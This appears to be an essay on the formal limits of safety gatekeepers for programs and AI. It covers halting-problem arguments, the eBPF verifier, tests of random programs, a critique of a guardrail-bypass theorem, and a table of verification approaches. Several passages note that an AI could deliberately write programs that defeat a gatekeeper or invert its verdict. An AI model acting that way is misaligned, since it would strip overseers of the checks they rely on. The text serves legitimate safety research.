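Suppose the only rule is that a program must never open a safe. One program checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. It obeys the rule only if no such number exists, which is Goldbach's conjecture. Nobody has proved the conjecture, so nobody can yet certify the program.

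Turing's halting theorem turns this example into a general proof. For any computation, someone can write a program that runs it and opens the safe if it ever stops. This program is safe exactly when the computation runs forever. A gatekeeper that could eventually certify every safe program, and never an unsafe one, could therefore confirm every case in which a computation runs forever, which Turing's theorem implies no procedure can do. Confirming that a program is unsafe is easier, because anyone can run it until it opens the safe.

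The proof makes three assumptions. The programming language must be able to express any computation, with no limit on time or memory. The rule must be about what a program visibly does. The gatekeeper must base each decision on evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

With a time limit, a gatekeeper can judge every program correctly, but only by using a lot of computation. A program can get the gatekeeper's verdict on itself and then do the opposite, which makes any verdict given before time runs out wrong for that program. Pérez-Acle tested eight gatekeepers against programs of this kind, and only the one that ran each program for the full time limit gave a correct verdict.

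Gatekeepers can still be useful, because they don't have to recognise every safe program. They need a checkable list that contains every program they must allow and no unsafe ones. The eBPF verifier, which checks small extensions to an operating system, works this way and rejects some safe extensions because it can't prove them safe. This supports Omohundro's point that developers can design systems for verification. Developers can also require something visible, such as a signed record before each action, and confirm it from a finite log.

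Pérez-Acle also generated 2.2 million random programs. About 1.6% were unsafe, and running each program for 128 steps caught all the known unsafe ones. A random program is therefore unlikely to defeat a gatekeeper, but an AI could deliberately write one that does.

Not every claim of this kind holds up. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) concludes that some forbidden prompts will get past any set of guardrails, whatever the AI's architecture. The proof adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's theorem. It concerns statements that every program that prints a given forbidden prompt is longer than *n* bits. For large enough *n*, no checker can prove such a statement, even when it is true.

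But that statement is about how far one can compress the prompt, not whether the policy forbids it. Suppose a policy forbids every prompt that contains the word "bomb". A one-line filter will catch them all, although no checker can prove that the longest and most random of them can't be generated by a short program. So the conclusion doesn't follow from the proof. Vassilev may still be right that no guardrails are perfect, since people can disguise a request in endless ways. The best evidence for this claim is the many successful attacks on today's language models, which are not evidence about every architecture.

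### Formal guarantees on the five tests

| Result | Scope | Fit | Tolerance | Content | Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking outputs against a world model | Passes | Good for chips and software, poor for biology and society | Measurable if someone can limit the model's errors | Strong if the specification is right | Exists for software, but not for a general AI |
| Proof about a trained network | Fails | Exact for that network | Further training can invalidate it | Strong, but only for tiny tasks | Exists for very small networks |
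| ARC's estimates | The conjecture passes, but each estimator fails | Good for random networks, unknown for trained ones | Unknown | Would cover rare failures | Exists for simple networks |
| Aligned-PAC testing | Passes | Depends on how well the requirements represent what people want | Small changes in the mix of requirements cause small errors | Weak for rare disasters | Testers could use it now |
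| Infra-Bayesian guarantees | Fails, because they assume a way of learning | Unknown for trained networks | Allows incomplete hypotheses | Limits losses from ignorance | None for large systems |
| Limits on gatekeepers | Passes | Good for programs in general-purpose languages | A weaker form holds under time limits | Rules out perfect gatekeepers | Designers can apply it directly |

One large experiment could resolve much of the dispute over checking outputs. Researchers would choose a real task where harm can be measured, such as balancing a regional electricity grid, and fix the world model, specification and verifier in advance. They would then test several AI systems that differ in structure and learning algorithm, including one designed after these were fixed. Some of the systems should try to cause harm that the verifier misses.

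The experiment would greatly weaken the critics' case if harm stayed within the proved limit for every system and the verifier approved enough useful actions to beat ordinary control software. It would do the same to the defenders' case if each new AI found another gap in the world model, or if the verifier rejected almost everything. The limit couldn't be too strict to test in a reasonable time, because confirming a rate of no more than one failure in 10,000 days with 95% confidence would require about 30,000 days without a failure. Researchers could shorten this by running the experiment on many grids at once.

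Work on network internals needs a different test. Researchers could use a trained network's weights to predict how often it fails in a rare way that random tests have missed, then search for those failures to check the prediction. If they repeated this on a network with a different architecture, the amount of work they had to redo would show how much of the method carries over.
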